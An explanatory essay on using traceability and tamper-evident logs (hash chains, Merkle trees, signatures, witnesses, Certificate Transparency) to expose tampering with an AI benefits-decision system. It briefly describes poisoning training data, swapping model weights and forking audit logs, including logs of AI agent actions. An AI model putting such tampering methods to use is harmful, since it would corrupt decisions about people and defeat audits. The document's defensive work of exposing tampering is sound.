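# Traceability as a check on tampering with AI systems

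## What is traceability, and what tampering is it meant to expose?

Traceability is the ability to connect what a system did to records of how people built it, which parts and inputs it used, and who was responsible. Software engineers have long asked for it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) presents two official definitions. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international software standard, defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two or more things, especially where one came before the other. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the ability to follow any security-relevant action back to the person or organisation on whose behalf it happened.

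AI systems make this harder because much of what shapes their behaviour sits in files that anyone with the right password can quickly overwrite. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. He says records of the system's construction and mechanical operation have to connect to the goals of the people who govern it. Kroll derived a set of software requirements from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, compared them with the available tools and found gaps.

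A check for tampering relies heavily on one part of that definition of traceability, which Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* as being able to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. If the records tie a decision to its exact components (the weights a model learned in training, the code, the settings and the decision threshold) and to the input data used for that decision, then swapping a component or editing an input creates a mismatch with the records. The check tests integrity, which means that nobody has changed or replaced parts, inputs or records without authorisation.

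### One application, from training data to letter

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency buys a model from a vendor, runs it on a cloud host's servers, and approves every application that scores at least 0.70. One applicant's true score, meaning the score the approved model computes from her correct details, is 0.74. Whether the model treats people like her fairly is a separate question, and even a perfect set of records could leave it unresolved.

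She should get an approval. She gets a refusal. Her margin is only 0.04, and someone could have wiped it out at any of these points:

1. The vendor trains the model on past applications and their outcomes. Someone who can add to that training data, or relabel some of it, could teach the model to mark down people who share a postcode with her.
2. Training ends with a file of weights. Someone could edit the file or put another in its place, at the vendor, on the way to the agency, or months later on the host's disk.
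3. A program converts her application form into numbers for the model. One altered line could treat her monthly income as weekly.
4. The host could save money by running a smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Most scores would hardly move, but an applicant near the threshold could drop below it.
5. Somebody raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75. She still scores 0.74, and now she fails.
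6. The agency takes her earnings from a tax database, where someone has changed 1,400 a month to 2,400. The right model with the right settings now gives her, say, 0.61.
7. The model computes 0.74, and a program between the host and the agency passes on 0.64.
8. The agency receives 0.74 and a member of staff sends a refusal anyway, perhaps editing the case file afterwards so that the two agree.

She can't tell these apart because all she has is the letter, but they leave different traces. Someone can detect the raised threshold by comparing the setting in force that day with the one the agency approved. The doctored income can be detected only by checking it against an older or separate copy of her earnings, such as her own payslips.

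*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as training datasets, risk assessments and validation criteria. Her case requires both kinds. The host's log might show that a file named "model-v3" produced her score on 9 March, but the vendor's release record is needed to establish whether that file was the model the agency bought.

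### Why explanations, logs and tests are not enough

Suppose an applicant asks an agency why it refused her. Someone has changed her recorded income to 2,400, and the agency's explanation tool lists high income as the main reason. The tool correctly describes the calculation, but the calculation used a false number. Kroll raised a related concern in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). Explanations of wrong outputs can be plausible, and people are inclined to believe answers that come from a machine.

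*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran in a particular instance. Explanations mostly help with the first, but someone checking whether a single decision was tampered with needs to know how the program ran in that instance.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails record the order and structure of events but do not explain what caused them. A trail could show that a threshold went up on a Monday and refusals went up on the Tuesday, but someone would still have to work out whether the first change caused the second.

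Ordinary logging is closer to what the applicant needs, and most organisations already do some of it. But developers write logs to find faults, and the people who run the machine can often edit them. An entry that reads "model-v3" links the decision only to a name, and anyone with access can give a different file the same name. The records also tend to be disorganised. In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later investigators want to know which version was live, which settings were active, who approved the rollout and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

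Investigators can merge logs into provenance graphs, which link events to their origins, but these graphs often lack both the precision to match events and any protection against tampering, according to *When is logging sufficient* (2025). Policy documents have begun to recommend that protection separately from logging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, tool calls and outputs, and that the organisations deploying the agents add tamper-evidence.

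Output testing, which means running cases through the system and examining the results, finds problems that traceability would miss. Kroll cites ProPublica's review of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions, which found that the score wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll attributes the gap to arrest rates combined with the score's design, so it could arise without tampering. Tests are less effective at detecting tampering. They give evidence only about the model as it was when tested, and their results don't change if an adversary alters one person's recorded income.

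### Who might do it

A record's value as evidence depends on who could have rewritten it. The four possible adversaries in the benefits case differ in both the records they control and the damage they can do.

| Adversary | What it can alter | Records it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Whatever it can break into or feed: public data that the vendor collects for training, files in transit, the host's servers, the tax database | None at first; after a break-in, the logs on the machines it has entered |
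| Supplier (the vendor or the cloud host) | Vendor: training data, weights and code before delivery, and every later update. Host: the model that actually runs, its settings, the score it returns | Vendor: training, testing and release records. Host: logs of each run |
| Insider at the agency, vendor or host | Whatever their account permits: a threshold, an income field, an approval | The entries their account can write or delete; for an administrator, possibly the whole log |
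| The agency itself | The threshold, the inputs, the decision and the letter | The case file, the decision log, and usually everything the applicant gets to see |

Insiders can attack the record as well as the system. Ferraiuolo, Behjati and colleagues (2022) describe a malicious reviewer who approves software containing a backdoor (a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later) and then hides the approval. Requiring human review of all code does not prevent this, because the review did take place. A copy of the approval that the reviewer cannot reach would expose the reviewer.

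That idea is old enough to appear in the origin of the word "control", which Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn (2022), in *Traceability*, trace to the French *contre-roule*, a duplicate document for cross-checking the original. They also warn that traceability schemes tend to empower whoever collects and stores the data. Their evidence comes from blockchains, shared ledgers whose promoters promised the opposite.

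The agency is the difficult case in the table because it makes the decision, keeps the file on it, and would normally investigate a complaint. In a talk titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll observed that affected people rarely have access to the full basis for such decisions, and that someone who suspects an error has little recourse. The applicant is in this position because she bears the consequences of the decision but controls none of the records.

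### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Traceability works like the foil seal on a jar, which doesn't stop anyone from opening the jar but lets a buyer see whether someone has. It makes a record tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected even if nothing prevents them. A tamper-proof record, which nobody could change, is hard to achieve when the record is a file on a computer that some administrator controls.

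Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* describes the benefit as cryptographic proof that nobody has unexpectedly changed the data. This proof covers only changes made after the data is recorded. If someone had already changed her income to 2,400 by then, the log will preserve 2,400.

A seal is also useless if nobody checks it. Suppose an inspector re-checks a random 1% of the agency's decisions and always spots an alteration in the ones selected. An adversary who altered 300 decisions would escape detection about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), but one who altered only the applicant's would escape 99% of the time. Spot checks therefore protect well against bulk fraud but hardly protect a single applicant, unless she can trigger a check of her own case.

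Someone must also be able to act on what the check finds. Chappidi and colleagues rely on a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes an account to a forum that can investigate and respond. For the applicant, that forum might be an appeals tribunal with the power to order a fresh decision. Without such a forum, finding a mismatch would not help the applicant. Kroll points out that systems can stay opaque even when all the necessary data exist, because the authorities do nothing with them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the hazards behind accidents such as Bhopal and the *Challenger* explosion were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them.

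Mismatches can also have innocent causes. A vendor may patch the model overnight without anyone filing the approval, or staff may skip the paperwork. In a survey of 100 practitioners, Chappidi and colleagues found evidence of employees resisting the record-keeping that accountability rules imposed on them. The wider half of Kroll's definition matters for security because a threshold of 0.75 could result from an attack or a lawful change of policy, and only a record of who decided on it, and with what authority, can distinguish the two.

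A mismatch also does not by itself identify a culprit. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) sets a stricter standard, under which a protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party whose departure from the rules caused a security violation. Suppose the host's log has 0.74 and the agency's file has 0.64. Each can accuse the other of lying, and the two logs alone cannot show who is right. If the host had digitally signed the score it sent, the agency would have to produce a 0.64 signed by the host to support its claim.

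### Five cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fixed-length value that an algorithm computes from data. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their audit-trail software, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible if the algorithm is sound. The agency can therefore record the hash of the model it approved and later compare it with the hash of the file on the host's disk. This check fails if the adversary can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A plain hash also doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. There are only 101 two-decimal scores from 0.00 to 1.00, so anyone who obtains a plain hash of the applicant's score can hash all 101 and see which one matches.

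A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the signed data. The vendor keeps its secret key, publishes a matching public key, and signs the hash of its weights. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. In a design for Sigsum, a public log, a publisher submits a hash of its file and a signature over that hash, and the log's operator never receives the file. A valid signature does not rule out sabotage, because a vendor can sign a model it has sabotaged itself, and so can a thief who has stolen the vendor's key.

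A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner can reveal the data later but cannot change them. A simple way to make one is to join the data to a long random number and hash the two together. The random number prevents the kind of guessing that exposed the applicant's score. The agency could commit to its 0.70 threshold before any applications arrive, without revealing it to applicants. If the agency later refuses someone who scored 0.74 and claims the threshold was 0.75, a tribunal can demand the threshold and random number behind the commitment and check that they produce the published hash, which 0.75 will not.

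A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Even if the vendor regards its weights as a trade secret, the host could prove that the model with the committed weights gives 0.74 on the applicant's committed inputs, and the checker would learn nothing more about the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies this idea to software audits of AI systems. Such a proof covers only the exact statement, so if the committed inputs included the doctored income, the host could prove a score of 0.61 just as soundly.

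Attestation is a signed statement about which software or model ran. A dishonest host can sign a false statement. Hardware attestation is stronger because a chip signs the statement with a built-in key. Typically the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, and the agency compares that hash with the one it expected. The agency then no longer has to trust the host's statement, but it must trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has extracted the key.

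All of this depends on the underlying algorithms staying unbroken, which can't be taken for granted. In July the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify such an attack by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and checking whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. An attacker who could do the same to the vendor's signature scheme could sign a substitute model in the vendor's name.

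Then on 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) argues from the episode that readiness now depends more on being able to switch algorithms than on trusting any one of them. Records need this flexibility more than most data do, because an applicant may appeal a benefits decision years after the decision letter. Whoever keeps the applicant's file should note which algorithm produced each hash and signature, and renew them under a sound algorithm before the old one fails. Renewing them later would not show that the record is authentic, because anyone could have recently forged the old signature.

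## How can a record reveal that it has been changed?

Suppose the cloud host in the benefits case logs every score in an ordinary text file, and entry 5, the applicant's score, is 0.74. An administrator who wants the log to match the applicant's refusal letter can open the file, change 0.74 to 0.64 and reset the modification date. The file is then identical to the one an honest host would have if the applicant had scored 0.64.

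One old remedy is to keep a copy where the administrator can't reach it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted computer could send each entry there as soon as it wrote it. Their own scheme is for machines with only occasional contact with a trusted computer. It lets the trusted computer detect deletions, but preventing them takes write-once hardware such as a recordable disc or a printout.

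### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the entries before it. Every entry gets a chain value, which is the hash of the previous chain value joined to the new entry. For the applicant's entry:

c5 = hash(c4, entry 5)

The first entry has no predecessor, so Schneier and Kelsey start the chain from twenty bytes of zeros. If someone changes 0.74 to 0.64 in entry 5, c5 changes, and so do c6, c7 and c8. Anyone who wrote down the original c8 can recompute the chain and see that the new c8 doesn't match. The same check detects inserted, removed or moved entries.

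The administrator can also recompute the chain after the edit. Four hashes give new values for c5, c6, c7 and c8, and the altered log is then internally consistent. A hash chain alone therefore catches only forgers who fail to recompute it. Catching the others requires something the administrator can't access or change, such as a secret that no longer exists on the machine or a copy of the original c8 held by someone else.

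### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey use a disappearing secret. Their tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that depends on both some data and a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce it. The logging machine and the trusted computer start by sharing a random key, A0. For each entry after that, the logging machine does the following:

1. It computes the entry's chain value.
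2. It computes a MAC of the chain value under the current key and stores the MAC with the entry.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, so A6 = hash(A5).
4. It permanently erases the old key.

A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in after entry 8 finds only the key A9 on the machine. To change entry 5 without detection, the intruder would need to compute a new MAC with A5, but cannot work back to A5 from A9. The trusted computer kept A0, so it can hash forwards to any key it needs and check the MACs.

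The scheme leaves a small gap, because entry 8 is unprotected if the intruder arrives after the machine has written it but before the machine has erased A8. The scheme also assumes that the machine really can erase a key. Cloud hosts often save snapshots of a running machine so that they can restore it later, and anyone holding a snapshot that included A5 could forge everything from entry 5 onwards.

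The scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key, which the trusted computer can give to an outsider. A tribunal could therefore read the applicant's entry without reading anyone else's, and it could not use the key to change the entry without detection.

But the tribunal would have to rely on the trusted computer, since whoever holds A0 can derive every later key and forge the entire log. The host also has to be honest at the start, because a dishonest host would keep A0. Schneier and Kelsey's method protects an honest host's old records from a later intruder, but the applicant also needs protection from the host.

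### A tree over eight decisions

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, drop the assumption that the record keeper is ever honest. In their design the record keeper has no secret that matters to the check. It publishes a short value that fixes the whole log, and it must answer challenges from clients, who submit entries, and auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The short value is the root of a Merkle tree. For eight decisions the tree looks like this:

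```
                        root
               /                  \
           H1–4                    H5–8
          /    \                  /    \
      H1–2      H3–4          H5–6      H7–8
      /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    H1    H2  H3    H4      H5    H6  H7    H8
```

H1 is the hash of decision record 1, H1–2 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined, and so on upwards. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of each record before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

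Suppose the applicant has a copy of her own record and a root that she trusts. To prove that her record is entry 5, the host gives her three other hashes: H6, H7–8 and H1–4. She then computes:

1. H5, from her record;
2. H5–6 = hash(H5, H6);
3. H5–8 = hash(H5–6, H7–8);
4. root = hash(H1–4, H5–8).

If the last value matches the root she trusts, her record is in the log at position 5. This is an inclusion proof. She never sees the other seven records. If each record includes a long random number, as in a commitment, she also can't use H6 to guess her neighbour's record.

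Suppose the administrator now changes her score to 0.64. This changes H5, H5–6, H5–8 and the root, and leaves the other eleven of the fifteen hashes unchanged. The host can publish a new root, but it can't produce an inclusion proof that connects the altered record to the old root.

An inclusion proof shows only that a record is in the log behind one root. A host could give the applicant a valid proof for a record of 0.74 on Monday, then give a tribunal a valid proof for a record of 0.64 under a different root on Friday. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that the new log begins with all the entries of the old one, unchanged and in the same order.

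Say the host published a root on Monday when the log had six entries, and another on Friday when it had eight. In a common version of the tree, the two roots are:

- Monday's root = hash(H1–4, H5–6)
- Friday's root = hash(H1–4, hash(H5–6, H7–8))

The proof consists of H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. An auditor computes Monday's root from the first two hashes and Friday's root from all three, then compares both with the published values. If someone altered entry 5 on Wednesday, Monday's published root was computed from the original H5–6 and Friday's from a different one. The proof can include only one value for H5–6, so at least one of the roots won't match. The auditor can check this without reading any of the decisions, because the hashes higher up the tree depend on every entry below them.

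### How large the proofs get

Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by one hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the general rule that a log of N records needs a proof whose length is proportional to the logarithm of N. With 32-byte hashes, the sizes are:

| Records in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
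| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |

The 448 bytes match a measurement in *Right to History* by Zhang (2026), who built PunkGo. This program records the actions of AI agents on a personal computer in a Merkle tree. It handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds.

Crosby and Wallach tested a much larger log. They collected 4 million events from 13 of their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in this log took about 3,100 bytes. This is more than you would expect from the table, mainly because their proofs also include hashes leading to the newest entry, and each hash comes with 20 bytes of searchable labels. A hash chain would have needed every value between the event and the end of the log, an average of 40 million hashes or roughly 800 MB.

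Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second using one core of an ordinary desktop processor of the time, while the original trace averaged about ten a second. Digital signatures took 83% of the processing time, and moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The host can also sign only some of the roots, since a later root covers all the earlier entries. They estimated that signing one root in every 16 would allow 17,000 events a second. Storage was the larger burden, because the tree added 13.6 GB to 14.0 GB of events.

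The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for events among the latest 5 million, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, which it had to fetch from disk. An applicant appealing one old decision would not notice the difference, but an auditor re-checking a million old decisions would wait almost nine hours.

The searchable labels let a tribunal check that the host has returned every record of a given kind, which a single inclusion proof can't do. For example, a tribunal that suspects a pattern may want every refusal from March. Crosby and Wallach's method attaches a flag to each refusal, copies the flag to every node above it and includes the flags in the hashes. The host then returns the flagged records along with the hashes of the unflagged branches, and the tribunal can see that no flagged branch is missing. This works only if whoever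 submitted the records flagged them correctly.

The same flags allow a host to delete records it no longer needs or can no longer legally keep, and to prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single server, 1.92% of the total, and could discard 95.1% of the tree. Auditors have to finish before the deletion, because afterward the host can't produce proofs for roots that date from the deleted stretch of the log.

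### What an attacker can still do

Schneier and Kelsey concede that no security measure can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker has taken it over. From then on, the attacker controls what the machine logs. An attacker might even log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that investigators trust the entries in between. Contacting the trusted computer more often helps somewhat, because it shortens the time an attacker has before someone can notice. It also helps if a second organisation keeps its own log. If an intruder at the host sends the agency 0.74 but logs 0.64, the host's log will not match the agency's record of what it received.

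Deleting the latest entries is harder to detect, because cutting entries 7 and 8 off a hash chain leaves a valid chain of six. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an intruder who arrives after entry 8 holds the key A9, but needs A7 to write either a replacement for entry 7 or a valid closing entry in its place. The intruder therefore can't extend the shortened chain, but the log looks normal until another entry is due. If the machine writes an entry every minute, even when there is nothing to report, the deletion will show quickly. Crosby and Wallach tie each signed root to the number of entries it covers, so anyone who holds the root for eight entries can demand a consistency proof that a six-entry log can't supply.

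As with the applicant's doctored income, none of these methods can detect an entry that was false from the start. But logging does stop a liar from adjusting the story later. An official who logged an income of 2,400 in March can't replace it with a more convincing 2,100 in June after seeing the applicant's payslips. Any correction must be a new entry, with the old one still visible.

The remaining attack is to change an entry and rebuild the whole log. Crosby and Wallach measured a top speed of 38,000 insertions a second on one core, assuming that other processors handled the roots and signatures. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a log of 80 million entries in about 35 minutes. Zhang acknowledges this weakness in PunkGo, where anyone with full administrator rights, including the owner of a personal computer, can stop the program, edit the stored entries and reconstruct the tree. PunkGo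 can export its roots, but Zhang had not yet built a way for outsiders to compare them. Without an old root for comparison, outsiders cannot tell the rebuilt log from the original.

### Roots that outsiders hold

Storing roots where the forger can't change them makes a full rebuild detectable. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing them in newspaper advertisements. A 32-byte root is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so it fits in a small advertisement. To hide the rebuild, a forger would then have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

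A timestamping service is a quicker alternative. The host sends it a root, and the service signs the root together with the current time, without seeing the decisions. The signature is evidence that the root, and therefore every record beneath it, existed by that time, though a record could be much older. Crosby and Wallach narrow the time range by publishing a root at the end of every round, for instance every evening. If Monday's and Tuesday's roots are printed in a newspaper, a proof can show that the host logged the applicant's record between them, and in what order relative to the day's other entries. Once the applicant has the proof, she can check it against the newspaper without the host's help.

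An insider can alter any decision recorded since the agency last published a root without contradicting anything in print. If the agency publishes weekly, that covers up to a week of decisions. This may be enough to hide an alteration planned in advance, but it is much less useful to someone who decides to change the file after a complaint arrives a month later.

Organisations can also keep copies of each other's roots. In a variant from Schneier and Kelsey, two machines exchange their current chain values, and each records the other's value in its own log. If the host and the agency did this every hour, the host could not rewrite last week's scores without contradicting the agency's log, unless the agency rewrote its log as well. If the vendor or an outside auditor joined the exchange, more parties would have to collude to hide a change. All of this assumes that everyone receives the same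 root. A host that gives different people different roots is mounting a split-view attack, which independent witnesses make harder.

### When the cryptography weakens

On 5 December, three days after the US agencies' announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries behind it. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had expected to switch their own systems to these standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. A record keeper can't tell from the statement whether its own logs are affected, so it needs a plan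 in case either its signatures or its hashes stop being secure.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two ways to make it cheaper to attack RSA, a widely used method for signatures and encryption. The results concern obsolete 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

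One result involves a signing device that accepts data an attacker has chosen. Such devices usually sign a block of fixed length and fill the unused part with standard padding, which makes forgery harder. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, explains that the padding stops helping when the attacker controls about half of the block or more. The agents repeated another team's laboratory forgery in a simulation. According to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), they needed 391 core-years of computing (one processor core running for 391 years), compared with 1,380 for the earlier team. Factoring the key itself would take 500,000 to a million core-years.

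The attack also needs about 4 billion answers from the signing device. A log that signed 1,750 roots a second, like Crosby and Wallach's prototype, would take 26 days to produce them. The attack doesn't apply if the device hashes the message itself, which is a good reason to build a log's signing service that way. For attackers who control only a 32-byte hash, DeepMind estimated that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best, but nobody has run it at a realistic size.

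The other result would help someone who wants to factor many keys. After one large shared computation, about as much work as breaking a single key, each further 1024-bit key would take roughly one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods need. This figure is also calculated, and nobody has yet implemented the algorithm. The method would suit an attack on an archive of old decisions signed over the years with many different 1024-bit keys.

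*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains why anyone who can factor an RSA key can forge its signatures. An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Whoever finds p and q can compute (p − 1)(q − 1), and from that a secret exponent d such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy example with N = 33 and e = 3, the primes are 3 and 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone who knows d can sign the number 4 by computing 4^7 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can then check the signature by computing 16^3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number.

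The forger's 16 is the same 16 that the rightful owner would have produced, and the calculation is the same in any year. A forger who factors the host's key in 2035 can sign a false root and date it "March 2026", and no one could tell from the signature that the date is false. Antipov notes that NIST's guidance bars new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows people to check old ones. That is reasonable only if the checker has other evidence that the signature is old.

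### What depends on signatures and what depends on hashes

Hashes hold a Merkle tree together, while a signature shows who issued a root. Crosby and Wallach keep signatures out of the hashes entirely, so a host can replace its signature scheme without rebuilding the tree. The two kinds of failure do different damage to an old log:

| What fails | What a forger could do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
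| The signature scheme | Sign a false root and backdate it | Every record under a root that is in print or has a sound timestamp |
| The hash, in that people can create two records with the same hash | Prepare such a pair, log one of them, and later produce the other | Records logged before anyone could create such pairs |
| The hash, in that people can match the hash of a record they didn't create | Replace a record already in the log without changing the root | Nothing that rests on that hash alone |

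Algorithms do weaken over time in these ways. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used 1024-bit signatures and SHA-1, an older hash. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, which is the failure in the table's second row. This failure matters when the agency keeping the records is the suspect, because it writes the records itself and could prepare two with the same hash.

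Schneier and Kelsey's scheme depends on public-key encryption, even though it seems to avoid signatures after it starts. In its basic form, the logging machine encrypts the first key, A0, with the trusted computer's public key and sends it across the network. Someone who saved that message and broke the encryption years later would learn A0 and could derive every later key from it. Unless the trusted computer had already collected its copy of the log, that person could forge the entire log.

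### Renewing old records

If the signatures are weakening but the hash is still sound, one new timestamp can cover all 80 million records, because changing any record would change the root. The record keeper has a timestamping service date the latest root and its old signature or timestamp together, using a newer signature algorithm. A court in 2035 can then see that the old signature existed in, say, 2027, before anyone could have forged it.

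When a hash algorithm weakens, timestamping the old root again protects only the root, and a forger could still exploit the weak hashes beneath it to swap a record. The record keeper has to rehash every original record with a newer algorithm, build a new tree that also includes the old root and its timestamps, and get a timestamp for the new root. Someone checking a record later tests it against both trees. An altered record substituted during the renewal would fail against the old root, provided the old hash algorithm was still sound on the date of the new timestamp.

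Rehashing 80 million short records takes only minutes or hours. Missing data is a bigger obstacle, because the host can't rehash records it has legitimately deleted, even if it kept their hashes. The applicant doesn't have to depend on the host, however. If she kept her own record, her inclusion proof and the timestamped root, she can have all three together hashed and timestamped under newer algorithms.

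A newer algorithm can fail too, as Anthropic's July attack on HAWK showed. A record keeper could guard against this by getting two timestamps whose signatures rely on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. A new timestamp can't restore secrecy, though. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt every log entry, but if the encryption fails, anyone who copied the log beforehand can read it.

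## What if the organisation keeping the record is the adversary?

A dishonest cloud host can keep two logs. It records the applicant's true score, 0.74, as entry 5 and sends her a valid inclusion proof. It then copies the log, changes entry 5 to 0.64 in the copy, and adds every later decision to both. The applicant sees the original and the auditor sees the copy. At eight entries, the roots are:

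- applicant's root = hash(H1–4, H5–8), with H5 computed from 0.74
- auditor's root = hash(H1–4, H5–8), with H5 computed from 0.64

An organisation can create a split view by showing one version of the log to an applicant and another to an auditor. The applicant can still verify her inclusion proof, and the auditor can still confirm every month that the log has only grown. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) forked a log of 10,000 events at ten different points. Hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of the forks, because each branch is valid by itself.

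A host that has shown the applicant and the auditor different branches must keep showing the applicant hers for as long as she keeps checking, because no consistency proof can connect a root from one branch to a later root from the other. The host must also prevent her from comparing roots with the auditor.

### Comparing signed roots

Signatures turn such a comparison into evidence. Suppose the host signs each root together with the number of entries it covers. If the applicant and the auditor hold different signed roots for eight entries, anyone with the host's public key can verify that the host signed two versions. If the applicant's root covers eight entries and the auditor's covers twelve, they can ask the host for a consistency proof. An honest host can always supply one if it still has its data. If the host has given them inconsistent records, it can only refuse or claim a technical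 fault, which is suspicious but proves less than two conflicting signatures.

It is difficult to get observers to compare the roots they receive. The designers of Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites, expected browsers to exchange roots with each other, a method called gossip. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that this failed because the original design left the details to a later document and browsers have no obvious way to find each other. The internet's standards body eventually abandoned its attempt to specify a method. Benefits applicants would have the same trouble, since they rarely know each other and mostly deal with the agency.

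Gossip also fails if the attacker controls the victim's connections. A June 2026 post on Sigsum's mailing list gives the example of the iPhone that the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock in the San Bernardino case. Someone could have prepared a special update for that one phone and logged it on a separate branch. The phone was isolated, so it could not have compared roots with anyone.

### Witnesses

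A witness is an independent party that signs a log's root only if the log has grown consistently. It works like this:

1. The host sends each witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and remembers it.
3. The host attaches the signatures to the root.
4. The applicant's software accepts the root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

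The software needs only the witnesses' public keys for the last step, so the check works even on a phone that is offline. Witnesses never read the decisions, and their workload is light. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a trial witness whose operator load-tested it with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second.

Requiring more signatures on each root makes a split view harder to create. Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures. The host can then create a split view with one dishonest witness. It shows one branch to two of the honest witnesses and the other branch to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness signs both. If a root needs four signatures, the host needs three dishonest witnesses, because two conflicting roots need eight signatures between them and five witnesses can supply eight only if at least three sign both.

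With n witnesses and a threshold of k signatures (more than half of n), a split view requires 2k − n dishonest witnesses. A higher threshold makes the log less reliable, though. If four of five witnesses must sign and two go offline, the host can't publish any root that the applicant's software accepts.

If enough witnesses collude with the host, the applicant and the auditor receive different roots, each with a full set of valid signatures, and neither can tell that anything is wrong. The colluders remain at risk of exposure, because anyone who later obtains both roots can see which witnesses signed both. They also can't change a record covered by a root that the applicant already holds.

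### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the largest test of these ideas. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a website, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers trust each authority to issue them for any site. A single dishonest or hacked authority can therefore help someone impersonate a bank. Sigsum's *Follow up from weekly meet* lists the attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, among the incidents that motivated Certificate Transparency.

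*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) describes how Certificate Transparency works now. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits a preliminary version to several public logs. Each log operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The authority includes these promises in the final certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack them. There are six log operators, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt. Another 13 organisations run monitors, which download new entries, check that no existing entries have been changed or removed, and can warn website owners about certificates they never requested.

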